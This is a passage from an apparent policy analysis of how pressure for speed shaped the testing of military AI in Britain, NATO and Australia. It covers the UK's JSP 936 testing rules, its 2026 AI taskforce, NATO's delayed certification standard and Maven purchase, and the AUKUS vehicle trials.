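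The two sets of rules overlap where AI flies the aircraft, because a model that steers around other aircraft is part of what makes a drone safe to fly. Aviation approval would be poor evidence that a model used only to pick out tanks can tell a tank from a bus, since that model hardly affects whether the drone stays in the air.

### The 2025 review and the 2026 taskforce

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 backed calls for speed with funding and dates. The government committed at least 10% of the defence budget to new technology each year and promised to double investment in autonomous systems, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Defence AI Digest* (2025). It also planned a £1 billion "Digital Targeting Web" to connect weapons and other systems across the forces and begin operating by 2027, according to techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review*.

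A network like this is harder to test than its parts. If a strike depends on five systems that are each right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 95% of the time. Testers would need 59 failure-free runs of the whole chain to show with 95% confidence that it is at least 95% reliable. JSP 936 requires teams to consider failures that spread from one system to another, but the 2027 date was set before anyone could know how long that work would take.

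In June 2026 the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce that reports directly to the head of the armed forces. Its first projects include software for processing intelligence and planning operations. The taskforce received £100 million, according to the government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, but neither announcement specifies a share for testing.

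The taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls." The government also said that the taskforce would operate within strict policies and assurance processes, which suggests that JSP 936 still applies, but it did not list the controls that the taskforce may skip. Hegseth's strategy from five months earlier was more explicit and named testing as one of the things slowing AI down.

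The UK Ministry of Defence gave competition as its reason for adopting AI quickly. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), Defence Secretary John Healey and other leaders told staff that "we must adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries." They cited Ukraine's experience and did not name China. They aimed to make the newest commercial models available as soon as possible, even on secret networks, but set no equivalent of the Pentagon's 30-day target.

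In the same letter, the ministry promised to work with the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, to explore ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task." The ministry promised only to explore this, and nobody can yet do it for every task. Still, the leaders who demanded speed also asked for more capacity to test, as Flournoy's group would have predicted.

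The next prime minister, Andy Burnham, continued the push to field AI quickly. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an August agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a September partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. It also reports that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

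The Ukrainian data could make British tests much more realistic, as long as testers hold some of it back from the developers. Using it also adds work, because JSP 936 requires teams to record where data came from and assure its history from collection onward.

Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry carries out its policies. Britain has formally required testing since 2024, so openness is the more useful part of their proposal. The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, and it could provide more openness through the first review, which was due by November 2026.

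### NATO's certification standard

NATO has less power over its members than a defence ministry has over its army. NATO's 2021 AI strategy set six principles of responsible use, including reliability and governability, which NATO called a "baseline" for its members. In 2022 it created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which it described as a forum for the allies and the focal point of its work on responsible AI. A timeline in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024) dates an implementation plan for autonomy to the same year.

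The board's most concrete project was a certification standard. In February 2023, NATO announced that the board had started work on the standard and would finish it by the end of the year (NATO, 2023). The standard was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions show that their AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

In November 2024, eleven months after that date, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the board "is developing" the standard. It is unclear whether the board finished it.

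A common standard would have saved time as well as improving safety. If Norway had tested a drone thoroughly and recorded the results in an agreed form, Britain could concentrate on whatever was different about its own use. Without a common standard, British officials must check for themselves that foreign AI meets British policy. The delay in agreeing one therefore worked against faster adoption. A race with a rival doesn't explain that delay very well, and agreement among some thirty countries is usually slow anyway.

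Meanwhile, NATO became more specific about speed. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 still gave testing a prominent place and called for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation that would draw on test centers in member countries. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies agreed to the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which set a general limit of 24 months for bringing new technology into use.

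Two years is enough time to test most drones and software seriously, if testers begin early. But the two-year limit, like the first-capability targets in American purchasing, covers the whole adoption process, so a program that spends 20 months on contracts will have four months left for everything else, including testing.

In March 2025 NATO finished buying a version of Maven, the American targeting software, for its operational command. The purchase took only about six months from the statement of requirements, and NATO planned to start using the software within 30 days.

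American forces had used Maven for years before NATO bought it. Their experience would be good evidence about whether the software crashes or loses data, but weaker evidence about how officers from many countries, using different intelligence sources, would handle its suggestions. NATO announced how quickly it made the purchase but published no test results, though it may have run tests that it kept secret.

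### Australia and the AUKUS trials

Australia's Defence Strategic Review of 2023 held that the country could no longer count on ten years' warning of a major conflict, and called for "minimum viable capability" sooner instead of waiting for a perfect system. This is close to Hegseth's argument for an 85% solution.

Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. The research report gives project teams a checklist and a way to record risks, but it is not binding.

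More is public about Australia's trials with Britain and the United States under AUKUS, the three countries' security pact. In April 2023 the three countries flew and drove a mixed group of AI-enabled vehicles that worked together to detect and track military targets at Upavon, in southern England. The teams also retrained models during flight and exchanged models between countries. Later that year, in Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack and with their navigation signals disrupted.

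These trials measured abilities that matter in war, and the second tested the kind of interference that caused problems for early Ghost drones in Ukraine. But they were demonstrations and experiments rather than certification tests. The governments announced what the machines had done without publishing how many targets they missed, how many false alarms they raised or how jamming affected their performance.

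Retraining in flight is especially hard to certify because the drone would start using the new model before anyone could test it on 299 missions. The drone could test the model on stored pictures and return to the old one if the score dropped, but that would miss any new mistakes that the pictures don't cover. JSP 936 would require Britain to plan for such changes in advance and to have an assurance statement for any model it received from its partners.

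### The allies on the five measures

The trials and the 2021 method do not provide enough evidence to judge how urgency affected Australia's rules, staffing or oversight. More evidence is available for Britain and NATO, though it is uneven.

| Measure | Britain | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Stricter since November 2024, with duties that cover most military AI | Principles since 2021; certification standard late, and perhaps unfinished |
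| Exemptions and waivers | Teams may tailor requirements; the 2026 taskforce skips some unnamed controls | Members apply the principles themselves |
| Staff and money | Too few specialists; large new sums for AI, with the share for testing unclear | Too little evidence |
| Tests | Duties are public, but results mostly are not | No published results for Maven |
| Publication | Rules and a yearly self-assessment | Strategies and announcements |

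Britain wrote its strictest rules for testing AI while its leaders were calling for speed, much as the Pentagon did between 2021 and 2024. The two countries later made different decisions about testers. The British announcements of June 2026 used language about adversaries as urgent as Hegseth's, but they did not withdraw a testing duty or cut a testing office.

Britain, however, had no equivalent of the American testing office, so it had less to cut, and a British program could skimp on tests without anyone signing an order.
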